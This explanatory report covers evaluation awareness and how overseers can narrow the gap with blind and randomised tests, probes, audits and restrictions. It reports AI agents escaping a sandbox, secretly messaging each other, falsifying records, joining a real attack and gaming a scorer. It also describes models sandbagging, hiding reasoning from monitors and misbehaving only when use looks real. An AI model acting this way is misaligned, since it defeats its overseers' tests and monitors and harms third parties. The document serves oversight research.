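# Countermeasures when an AI system understands its overseers better than they understand it

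## The understanding gap and the five ways to narrow it

Developers test a new AI system before they release it, and the results help them decide what the system may do and who may use it. Relying on those results means assuming that the system will behave afterwards much as it did in the test. That assumption is less reliable for language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. They learn from an enormous body of human writing, which includes descriptions of how people test them, and some can tell a test from real use. A system's overseers are the people who test it, monitor it and decide how it may be used, together with the tools they use. These people often have only a rough idea of what the model computes and why. The understanding gap is the difference between how well a system understands its overseers and their tests and how well the overseers understand the system. Five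 measures aim to narrow the gap or limit the damage it can do: blind evaluations, randomised tests, interpretability probes, independent audits and capability restrictions.

An incident from July 2026 illustrates the problem. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises with an automatic scorer. Some of the exercises were mistakenly impossible to solve. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 1,200 did so, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to get the solutions to the exercises, as SC Media reported in *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*.

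Three outside investigators reached a different conclusion in August. Two worked for METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post under the same title, adds that this was the reason for joining the attack that the agents gave most often in their written reasoning.

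The agents were also wrong about the scorer. They had inferred from a published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they reached an answer, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI ran no such check. Within hours the agents had a shortcut to the right answer for any exercise, and submitting that answer would have earned full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected. Agents that understood their overseers better would probably have cheated sooner and much less conspicuously.

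The investigators' knowledge was also limited. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, at least 96 of which contained records that agents had falsified. They could not run the main model involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, did most of the reading. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the team's admission about possible lies in Sol's analysis: "we are not confident we would have detected it".

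### Two quantities

A system's knowledge of its overseers includes what their tests look like, when the tests run, what the scorer reads and what happens after a failure. It can learn this from training data, published papers, experience during training or, as in July, other agents. The overseers' knowledge of the system includes what it can do, what it tends to do, how it arrives at an answer and whether it has noticed the test.

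No common unit exists for the two, so nobody can subtract one from the other and report a number. A more workable comparison comes from Markus Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist who wrote about AI for the central bankers' meeting at Jackson Hole. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, defines understanding relative to a question. The question fixes a quantity *a*, a set of interventions under which the answer has to hold, and a tolerance ε. Someone with a picture *M* of the world understands the matter if, for every correct refinement *M′* of that picture and every intervention *i* in the set,

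|*a*(*M*, *i*) − *a*(*M′*, *i*)| ≤ ε.

This means that further true detail would not change the answer enough to matter. Understanding between two parties is asymmetric when one meets this standard for the other's responses, while the other fails it and systematically misreads the first.

In a safety test, the question might be how often a model will help with a dangerous request, and the interventions must include moving the model from the laboratory to real use. Suppose the model refuses when it recognises a test and complies otherwise. The overseers' description of the model, "it refuses", then fails once someone adds that detail to it, however many refusals they have recorded. Brunnermeier points out that a refinement can refute a claim to understand, while nothing can verify it conclusively, and this also applies to an assessor's claim to understand a model.

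The gap is defined relative to a question, so its direction can also differ from one subject to another. People have local, private and institution-specific knowledge that no training data contains.

### Why a passed test proves less

Brunnermeier uses aspirin to show that outcome tests can be enough. The drug went on sale in 1899, but a deeper explanation of how it works came only in 1971. Doctors could rely on clinical results in the meantime because aspirin has stable effects and does not adapt to the trial. A model that recognises a trial and changes its behaviour lacks this stability, so its test results can't be relied on in the same way.

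This problem arises only when a model both recognises a test and changes its behaviour in response. Brunnermeier notes that experiments from 2024 established that some models vary their behaviour with signs of monitoring, in settings that researchers built to bring this out, but did not establish how common this is in ordinary use.

Some invented figures make the loss concrete. Overseers start with a 10% suspicion that a system is unsafe. A safe system always passes their test. An unsafe one fails nine times in ten if it does not recognise the test, and always passes if it does. With *r* for the chance of recognition, an unsafe system passes with probability *p* = *r* + 0.1(1 − *r*), and Bayes' rule puts the chance that a system is unsafe, after a pass, at

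0.1*p* / (0.1*p* + 0.9).

If the system never recognises the test, a pass cuts the suspicion from 10% to 1.1%. A pass cuts it to 5.8% at *r* = 0.5 and 9.2% at *r* = 0.9. At *r* = 1 it stays at 10%, so the overseers learn nothing. Repeating the test adds little if the system recognises either all tests of a given kind or none of them. At *r* = 0.5, even an endless run of passes then only lowers the suspicion to 5.3%.

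The overseers can get back to 1.1% by making the test unrecognisable. They can also keep the test as it is, use another method to find out when the system recognised it, and discard those passes. In the example, this discards half their results.

### Where the idea comes from

Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows things the principal does not. The principal copes through monitoring, contracts and the power to dismiss the agent. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers how this relation would change under a hypothetical superintelligence with authority to govern. The relation could invert, with the agent understanding the principal far better than the principal understood the agent. That would undermine the monitoring on which delegation depends.

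Brunnermeier thinks that even today's AI agents fit the standard model badly. An employer may not see how hard an employee works, but can understand what an inspection finds. With an AI agent, the decision rule itself is hidden, and an inspection may produce records that nobody can interpret. Asking the agent helps little, because the same opaque process produces its explanation.

In AI safety, the problem goes back to alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who called it "informed oversight" in 2016. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) gives a short formal version. Agent A produces an action *y*, overseer B responds with a reward B(*y*), and B wants the reward to track the true value U(*y*). B can fail at this even when B is the more intelligent of the two. Suppose A solves a Sudoku and submits part of the solution. B can solve Sudokus too, but B's solutions mostly disagree with the part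 A submitted, and B cannot tell whether that part belongs to any complete solution. B lacks a fact that A learned while solving the puzzle. General intelligence is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap, and an overseer cannot assume that using a stronger model as the monitor will close it. As one remedy, jessicat considers letting B see A's thought processes, which only works if B understands something about how A thinks.

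Later writing on AI safety uses "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including that it is a model, how developers train such models, and whether it is currently being trained, tested or used. The term covers much of the system's side of the gap but not how well overseers understand the system. A model with modest situational awareness can still be a problem for overseers who know almost nothing about it.

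Brunnermeier distinguishes "asymmetric understanding", his own term, from asymmetric information. Two bond traders may have different information about the next interest-rate decision and still know exactly what the other means by a rise. Asymmetric understanding arises when one side cannot translate the other's decision rule into its own concepts. His example is move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which professional commentators first took for a mistake. The asymmetry disappeared once they understood the move's logic, so such a gap can close. *Discussion of Brunnermeier*, a discussant's slides, summarizes the idea as AI being able to model humans easily, while humans cannot easily model AI. Brunnermeier treats asymmetric understanding as an adverse scenario worth preparing for, but expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the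 risks.

None of this requires a hostile system. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a robot and a warehouse operator who share the same reward, so neither has any reason to deceive the other. Only the operator knows how she values the outcomes, and only the robot knows whether the grasp it proposes is safe. A safe grasp is worth +430 and a hazardous one −840, and the operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. Her estimate of the grasp's value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would let it go ahead even if the robot asked for a review. Asking reduces the shared reward by 100. The robot can see that the shelf will give way, but it expects a request to change nothing, so it doesn't ask and brings the stack down. If the two had agreed beforehand that a request means danger, the robot would have asked and she would have stopped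 the grasp.

Training can also produce a gap without intent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Terms an assessor needs

*Evaluation awareness* is a system's ability to tell a test from real use, whether or not its output mentions the fact. The system relies on *cues*, which are features of a task that give evidence for or against its being a test, such as an invented company name or a problem with a suspiciously tidy answer. *Sandbagging* means performing below one's real ability in a test, which distorts measurements of what a system can do. Measurements of what it tends to do are distorted if it behaves well only because it is being tested.

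Assessors with *black-box access* see only inputs and outputs. With *white-box access* they also see the model's weights (the parameters it learned in training), its activations or its training data. The July investigators' access was somewhere in between. They could read the agents' raw written reasoning but could not run the main model.

*Activations* are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Engineers can record all of them and still not know why the model gave its answer. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as deception, from activations. *Steering* changes what the model does by adding a direction to the activations or removing one.

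Two figures describe how good a detector is, whether it reads activations or text: the share of deceptive cases it catches and the share of harmless cases it flags, called the *false positive rate*. When deception is rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If ten of 10,000 conversations are deceptive, a detector that catches nine of them and has a 1% false positive rate will also flag about 100 harmless conversations, so only about one alarm in twelve is real.

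*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two deceptive answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and three honest ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Because AUROC averages over every alarm threshold, a detector with a high AUROC may still miss most deception at the threshold its users need to keep false alarms tolerable.

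### What each measure acts on

| Measure | What the overseers do | Effect on the gap | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind evaluation | Build a test that the system cannot tell from real use; in a double-blind one the graders also do not know what they are grading | Lowers what the system knows | A cue that the overseers overlooked |
| Randomised test | Let chance decide the timing, content or selection of tests | Lowers what the system can predict | The system recognises the test when it arrives |
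| Interpretability probe | Read a property from the system's activations | Raises what the overseers know | The probe reads something other than the intended property |
| Independent audit | Give outside assessors access to the system and its records | Raises what the overseers know | The developer withholds what matters |
| Capability restriction | Limit what the system can learn, reach or do | Lowers what the system knows, or limits the harm while the gap remains | The system gets round the limit |

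Blind and randomised tests are easy to confuse. A system may know that its developer tests one conversation in a hundred without knowing which one. Central banks have traditionally kept markets guessing with deliberately vague statements, but Brunnermeier similarly argues that only genuine randomisation remains robust under asymmetric understanding. Anyone with a good enough model of the person who chose to be vague can anticipate that choice, but the model doesn't help them predict a random draw.

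The July case shows how much can stay unknown after a serious audit. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Some auditors now want an ongoing place inside the developer as embedded evaluators. What auditors and test designers publish can also help AI systems understand their overseers, as the ExploitGym paper did when the agents read it.

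The table lists two effects for capability restrictions because the term covers two kinds of measure. Keeping documents about a test out of a system's reach reduces what it knows, while cutting its network access limits what it can do with that knowledge. Both kinds depend on enforcement. OpenAI had meant to block direct internet access in July, but the agents reached the internet anyway.

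## Measuring how well a system recognises a test

In the invented example above, the value of a passed test depended on *r*, the chance that an unsafe system recognises the test. Nobody can observe *r* directly. Assessors can ask a model whether a conversation looks like a test, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, train a classifier on its activations, or change the cues in a task and see whether the model's behaviour changes. These methods measure different things and often disagree, so readers need to know which method produced a "rate of evaluation awareness" to interpret it.

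### Asking the model

Needham and colleagues (2025) measured recognition as an ability by having nine leading models judge whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the study's best AUROC as 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. People making the same judgements reached 0.92 overall.

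Li and colleagues rebuilt the method with newer material, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They append a closed question to a transcript, such as whether a user or a grader will receive the output, and the model answers "test" or "real". A transcript's score is the share of questions the model answers with "test". Across twelve models, the AUROC of these scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, and the newest model tested in each commercial family did best. The 2025 figures are therefore out of date, but the two datasets differ too much to treat the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 as a measure of progress. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is newer than any OpenAI model in the comparison.

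The results depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind tasks from two well-known benchmarks, it almost never answered "test". When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it answered "test" about nine times in ten. Needham and colleagues used the same five questions, chosen for GPT-4.1, on every model. Li and colleagues instead used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each model from a pool of twenty. They found that a fixed set can understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08.

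The real-use transcripts can distort the result too. All the models Li and colleagues compared rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in scores, when it should have explained none. Having the tested model rewrite the last few messages did not remove the effect. An assessor should take real-use transcripts from the same model family as the model under test, because otherwise the result will partly measure which model wrote them.

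Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test also suggests that possibility to it. If the question raises suspicion equally for every transcript, the AUROC stays the same because the transcripts' order doesn't change. But if it raises suspicion more for ambiguous real conversations, the AUROC is wrong, and researchers can't detect the error from the data. A model could also lie about what it recognises, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither they nor earlier researchers tested for this.

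They treat their figures as an upper bound, reasoning that a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unasked. That seems too generous, because it assumes that the model answers honestly and that the questions are well chosen. A model in the middle of a task may also see cues that a transcript leaves out, such as how quickly a tool responds.

### Reading the written reasoning

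Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Assessors search it for remarks about being tested, usually with a second model as the judge. The judge needs a rule for what counts. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a seven-point scale and counts remarks about a "sandbox" or an "artificial scenario" as awareness, even if the model never uses the word "test".

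This method measures whether a model brings up the test unprompted, which can change independently of its ability to recognise one. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed the model o3 through the part of its training that aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Its ability to tell tests from real use when asked afterwards did not improve significantly, so an assessor who had only asked the model would have missed the rise.

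They also found that the question "does the model think it is being tested?" often had no clear answer. In one scenario, o3 wrote of "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in the same passage. In others, it speculated about hidden checks without deciding what kind of environment it was in. They therefore measured a broader category, *metagaming*, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. Such reasoning counts even if the model doesn't take the task for a test or guesses the scoring incorrectly.

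Metagaming rose on both alignment and capability tests, while remarks about being in an alignment test stayed at zero on the capability tests. Longer reasoning did not explain the rise, since in one scenario metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. A keyword search would have missed much of it, because o3 increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever it thought was grading it. The researchers found these terms only through extensive manual review.

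### Training a classifier on activations

Researchers can avoid the problem of asking the model by using a probe to look for the distinction between tests and real use in its activations. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, did this for Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probe they chose for further work had an AUROC of 0.816 on labelled prompts, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for a count of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction in the activations.

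They then ran the probe on four collections of prompts that researchers use to study deception. It classified 37% of the prompts in one collection as test-like, and more than 80% in each of the other three, up to a maximum of 100%. If the probe works as intended, much of this research used scenarios that the model could recognise as artificial.

Nguyen and colleagues picked the best of 80 layers using the same labelled prompts on which they report the score, which inflates it. The probe also responded to real users' maths questions when these resembled benchmark problems, so it may partly detect exam-like text.

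Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. They report that awareness, measured as the distance of the best probe's AUROC from 0.5, grows with model size along a power law. The curve is a weak basis for forecasts. The researchers left out the Qwen family, whose models did not follow the trend, Gemma-3-27B was an outlier, and only one model had more than 27 billion parameters. Changing the template that formats the conversation also changed the result for one model. Larger models plausibly tend to represent the difference between tests and ordinary use more clearly, but the data don't establish how fast this increases with size.

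*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it examined represents tests and real use differently at some layers, which suggests that the distinction is common. But a model can represent the difference without acting on it, and outsiders can't probe a model whose activations they can't see.

Anthropic compared internal and written signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), 6.5% of conversation turns showed awareness only in the internal reading, 0.8% only in the text, and 0.3% in both. Another 9.4% were unclear. The text therefore showed no awareness in about 96% of the turns with a clear internal sign. The internal reading also missed most of the turns in which the model openly mentioned a test, so neither method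 can replace the other.

### Changing the cues

To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, assessors need to run the same task many times with and without a cue and compare what the model does. In the anti-scheming study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that o3's remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" causally influenced how often it misbehaved.

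A model's capability score can change greatly with one sentence suggesting that it is in deployment. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. When they appended such a sentence, the model recovered 83% of the loss, bringing its accuracy to about 51%. Because the researchers had told Llama to underperform, this doesn't show that it would do so unprompted.

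The model's incentives also matter. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a quiz in which the model learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment, and a second version in which scoring below that threshold will. The model is told explicitly in both versions that it is being tested, but its reasoning about the test increased over training only in the first, which rewards underperformance. An awareness rate measured without such an incentive may poorly predict the rate in a test that has one.

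A system that recognises a test can also behave worse in it than it would in real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges a target to be fake, these results are much weaker evidence of danger. AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the card. Astra's belief that a target is fake is not reassuring on its own, because other developers' models had wrongly described parts of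 their environment as simulated before they caused real incidents.

Researchers can also suppress a model's internal representation of being tested. Anthropic found that this modestly increased some misconduct in Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. A simpler substitute is to sort existing runs by whether the reasoning mentions a test. OpenAI did this for Astra, which drew 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all the tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model mentioned a test. The check is worth making, but it can't remove runs in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it. Even experiments that vary a test's cues cover only those that researchers thought to change.

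### Rates in 2026

The Astra card contains some of the newest figures. Apollo Research ran six test environments designed to provoke deception or sabotage. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It replaced the last turn of each conversation with one produced by Astra or Sol, and used another model to simulate the tools.

| Model | Setting | Sign of awareness | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
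| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, "max" reasoning effort | Written | 50.6% of samples |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, "xhigh" effort | Written | 41.1% of samples |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, "xhigh" effort | Written | 27.7% of samples |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | Written | 9.6% of tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks | Written | 2.8% of tasks |
| Several models | The original coding traffic | Written | 0.76% of tasks |
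| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behavioural tests | Internal | about 29% of transcripts |

Astra's rate varies fivefold with the task and the reasoning effort, so comparisons between models only make sense within one set of tests. Apollo had three days for its work and concluded that, with awareness this high, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Published figures for the same model can conflict. Forkast, a trade news site, reports 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint and 16% for Sol from Apollo's tests, whereas the Astra card gives 27.7% for GPT-5.5 and states that Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning. Anthropic described the problem qualitatively in the summary of its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, mentioning "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness with apparently modest effects on behaviour.

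The 0.76% rate comes from real work, so it measures false suspicion. Some of Astra's 9.6% may also reflect a general readiness to suspect tests rather than flaws in the replay. OpenAI therefore puts more weight on a direct comparison, in which it showed Sol the original and replayed versions of a task and asked which was real. Sol picked the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

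### Why silence is weak evidence

Most of these rates count only what a model writes down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) states that Astra's *monitorability*, or how well a monitor can detect misconduct from what a model writes and does, is lower than Sol's. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's reasoning was shorter, was more often empty or nearly empty, and less often contained incriminating information.

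Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. One instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the correct answer. It can also do more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models can.

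Astra could sandbag without being detected when OpenAI instructed it to, even by monitors built to catch sandbagging. In one test, it shortened its reasoning disproportionately just from learning that a monitor was present. These findings come largely from tests that pushed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, which suggests that tasks requiring long reasoning are harder to conceal, but recognising a test may not require much reasoning.

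A model's silence can be weak evidence that it has not recognised a test. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has recognised one. If a model that recognises a test says so half the time, silence lowers the chance to 18%. If it says so only one time in twenty, which is close to the rate in the Mythos figures, silence lowers the chance to 29%.

A fall in the rate of written metagaming is hard to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report a scenario that strongly nudges o3 to falsify a log. Between late capabilities training and release, metagaming in that scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned not to write its reasoning down. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya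 warn that training a model directly against such reasoning may only teach it to avoid detection.

### How much recognition can change the result

A limit on the damage follows from a short calculation. Let *P*(*c*) be the share of tests with a particular combination of cues *c*, and *Q*(*c*) the share of real tasks with it. Let *h*(*c*), between 0 and 1, be the average harm that the system does when it sees *c*. If tests and real tasks differ only in their cues, *h* is the same function in both. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

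*D* = ½ Σ |*P*(*c*) − *Q*(*c*)|,

which runs from 0, when cues are equally common in both, to 1, when they never overlap. The difference in average harm is then

harm in use − harm in tests = Σ *h*(*c*) (*Q*(*c*) − *P*(*c*)) ≤ *D*.

The sum is largest, and equals *D*, when the system does full harm on every combination that is more common in real use than in tests and no harm on the others. The same argument with tests and real use swapped shows that harm in tests can exceed harm in real use by at most *D*.

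*D* also limits how well anyone can recognise the tests. Suppose a classifier flags a set *A* of cue combinations as tests. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the share of tests it flags and the share of real tasks it leaves alone:

½ (*P*(*A*) + 1 − *Q*(*A*)) = ½ + ½ (*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)) ≤ ½ + ½ *D*.

The best possible classifier reaches this limit by flagging every combination of cues that is more common in tests than in real tasks. A balanced accuracy of 75% therefore means that *D* is at least 0.5. Suppose the only cue is an invented company name, which appears in 60% of tests and 10% of real tasks. Flagging it gives a balanced accuracy of (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 75%, and *D* is 0.5. A system that does harm whenever the name is absent does so in 40% of tests and 90% of real tasks.

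Published studies usually report AUROC, which also gives a minimum for *D*. At any threshold, the share of tests that a classifier catches can exceed its false positive rate by *D* at most. This caps its AUROC at 1 − (1 − *D*)²/2, so

*D* ≥ 1 − √(2 (1 − AUROC)).

If we ignore sampling error, the 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a distance of at least 0.53, and the 0.76 at the bottom of the range implies at least 0.31. The two collections of transcripts differ in subject as well as in cues, so these distances are not suitable for direct use in the harm formula.

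Both calculations give only a minimum for *D*, because a classifier that does badly may have missed a cue that the system uses. For example, a poor choice of questions lowered AUROC by up to 0.08 even though the model and the transcripts stayed the same. Similarly, Sol had difficulty telling replayed coding tasks from the originals, but Astra is more capable and may notice things that Sol doesn't. Only the best possible classifier would establish a maximum for *D*, and an assessor can't know that they have found it.

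### Recognising real use

Balanced accuracy treats tests and real tasks as equally common, but a widely used system handles far more real tasks. Suppose it handles 10,000 real tasks for every test, and a task contains a cue that is 100 times as common in tests as in real tasks. The odds that the task is a test are then 100 to 10,000, a probability of about 1%, even though the cue looks like a giveaway to a test designer.

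This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a system that wants to avoid being caught may behave well without believing it is in a test. Suppose it would lose 1,000 times as much by misbehaving in a test as it would gain by misbehaving in real use. It should then behave whenever the odds of a test are above 1 to 1,000, and the cue has raised them to 1 to 100. If the loss is 100,000 times the gain, it should behave even at the starting odds of 1 to 10,000. A system this cautious behaves well by default and can ignore test cues. To misbehave safely, it would have to recognise real use from some feature at least ten times as likely to appear there as in tests.

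Such a feature barely raises accuracy. Suppose 1% of real tasks have a feature that no test has, such as a long private history that would be hard to fake. A classifier that relies on this feature alone has a balanced accuracy of 50.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. A system that does harm only when it detects the feature passes every test but does harm in 1% of real tasks. This is consistent with the bound, since *D* can be as low as 0.01, but it means harm in 10,000 of every million real tasks.

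There is little evidence that current models recognise real use in this way. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns, and none of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment. These figures again cover only written reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also describe how a model might come to believe that nobody is watching, by inferring from a setting with sensitive data that the developer is less likely to log its actions.

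The ratio of 10,000 to 1 has to be accurate for the kind of task being tested. Tests may make up a tiny share of all coding requests but most of the cases where a model finds an unguarded password while working on an impossible task. If so, the opportunity to misbehave is itself the strongest sign of a test, and removing invented company names won't hide it.

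## Blind evaluations: hiding the test from the system and the answer from the graders

A blind evaluation aims to remove the cues that distinguish a test from real use, or to make them equally common in both.

If a test has fixed cues, a system can detect it and behave differently while being tested, as car regulators found with Volkswagen's diesel cars. The regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and following a published speed schedule. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. When the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen in September 2015, it said the cars emitted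 up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

Repeating the laboratory test would not have helped, because the cars recognised it every time. Regulators used a fixed schedule so that cars could be compared, and AI developers standardise their benchmarks for the same reason. The equivalent of a road test is harder with AI, because an unreleased model can do real damage on a live system. Developers therefore have to imitate real use before release and can measure actual use only afterwards.

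### The procedure

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) divides the cues that can reveal a test into two groups. Environment cues come from how the test was built, such as suspiciously convenient tools, results that contradict each other, or a user who doesn't behave like a real user. Task cues come from what the system has to do, such as helping with research that would change its own values. Careful engineering can remove most environment cues, but removing a task cue often changes what the test measures.

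An assessor can proceed as follows.

1. List the cues. Read transcripts of earlier tests, and ask models to explain how they told a test from real use.
2. Draw tasks from real use. Sample them at random from logs instead of picking the interesting ones, and remove personal details.
3. Rebuild the surroundings. Use the real product's instructions, tools and files, and keep a single record of the simulated world, so that a file the system deletes at step 10 is still missing at step 50.
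4. Try to see through the disguise. Give people and a classifier a mixture of tests and real tasks, and record how often they are right and what gave the test away.
5. Revise the test, then repeat step 4 with fresh material.
6. Run the test under grading rules fixed in advance. Record whether the system recognised it and whether it noticed the opportunity to misbehave.
7. Retire an item once someone publishes it, a developer trains on it or systems start to recognise it.

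Much of the recent evidence comes from Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated tests. One model, called the simulator here, reads a description of a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls. Another model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

The UK's AISI built its own version on top of Petri. Souly and colleagues intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to the model, and used them to rebuild the agent's instructions and tools. They took real coding sessions by AISI staff, had a model summarise each task, and ran the tasks again in the simulation. When shown a real session and a simulated one, the best model picked out the simulation 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The models could still identify the simulation when its tasks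 offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, and they often pointed to the high stakes, which were rare in the real sessions.

Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid when the task itself makes the system suspect a test, because the same task would raise the same suspicion in real use. This is right if such tasks do occur in real use and nothing else lets the system recognize the real ones.

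The usual measure for step 4 is the *realism win rate*. A judge model compares a test transcript with a real one, and the win rate is the share of pairs in which it mistakes the test for the real one. At 50% the judge can't tell them apart, and AISI's result corresponds to 38%. *Measuring eval awareness* reports two weaknesses. Judges favour whichever transcript comes second, and win rates make tests look more realistic than the same judges' ratings of single transcripts do. The gap is 4 to 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 to 45 for Sonnet 4.5. Assessors should therefore show each pair in both orders and use a strong judge.

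The real transcripts also have to resemble the test in subject and stakes. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with one another, and it tended to pick the harmful ones as the tests. A harmful scenario will look artificial next to routine coding sessions, however well built it is.

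### Writing and revising scenarios

Hand-built scenarios give the assessor the most control, and they can cover situations that haven't arisen yet. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how staff revised theirs by adding specific and varied names and places, cutting phrases that implied nobody was watching, and making opportunities for misconduct appear later and less conspicuously. They also added a classifier that sends implausible simulator messages back for rewriting before the tested model sees them. In Claude models, written remarks about being tested fell by a median of 21.7% with the new scenarios, 37.2% with the classifier, and 47.3% with both. Staff had revised the scenarios to reduce these remarks, so silent recognition may have fallen by less.

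Kissane and colleagues found that it also helped to give the simulator a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. In five scenarios that asked the model to fix a bug but included an impossible test, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge was Sonnet 4.5, so the true level is probably lower. The library made little difference in a scenario where the model learns that it will be shut down and could prevent it. The win rate stayed near 0% until the researchers rewrote that scenario, which raised it to 15.0% without the library and 19.3% with it.

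Revision can also be automatic. According to its abstract, *StealthEval* uses a probe to score prompts on a scale from test-like to deployment-like, and has a language model rewrite them to look more like real use. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, revise messages throughout a conversation. Before the simulator sends a message, a copy of the tested model criticises the draft and suggests how to make it more realistic. The simulator rewrites it, and another copy picks the more convincing version. In the main experiments, four drafts go through two rounds of this at every turn, and the selected versions are then compared to choose one.

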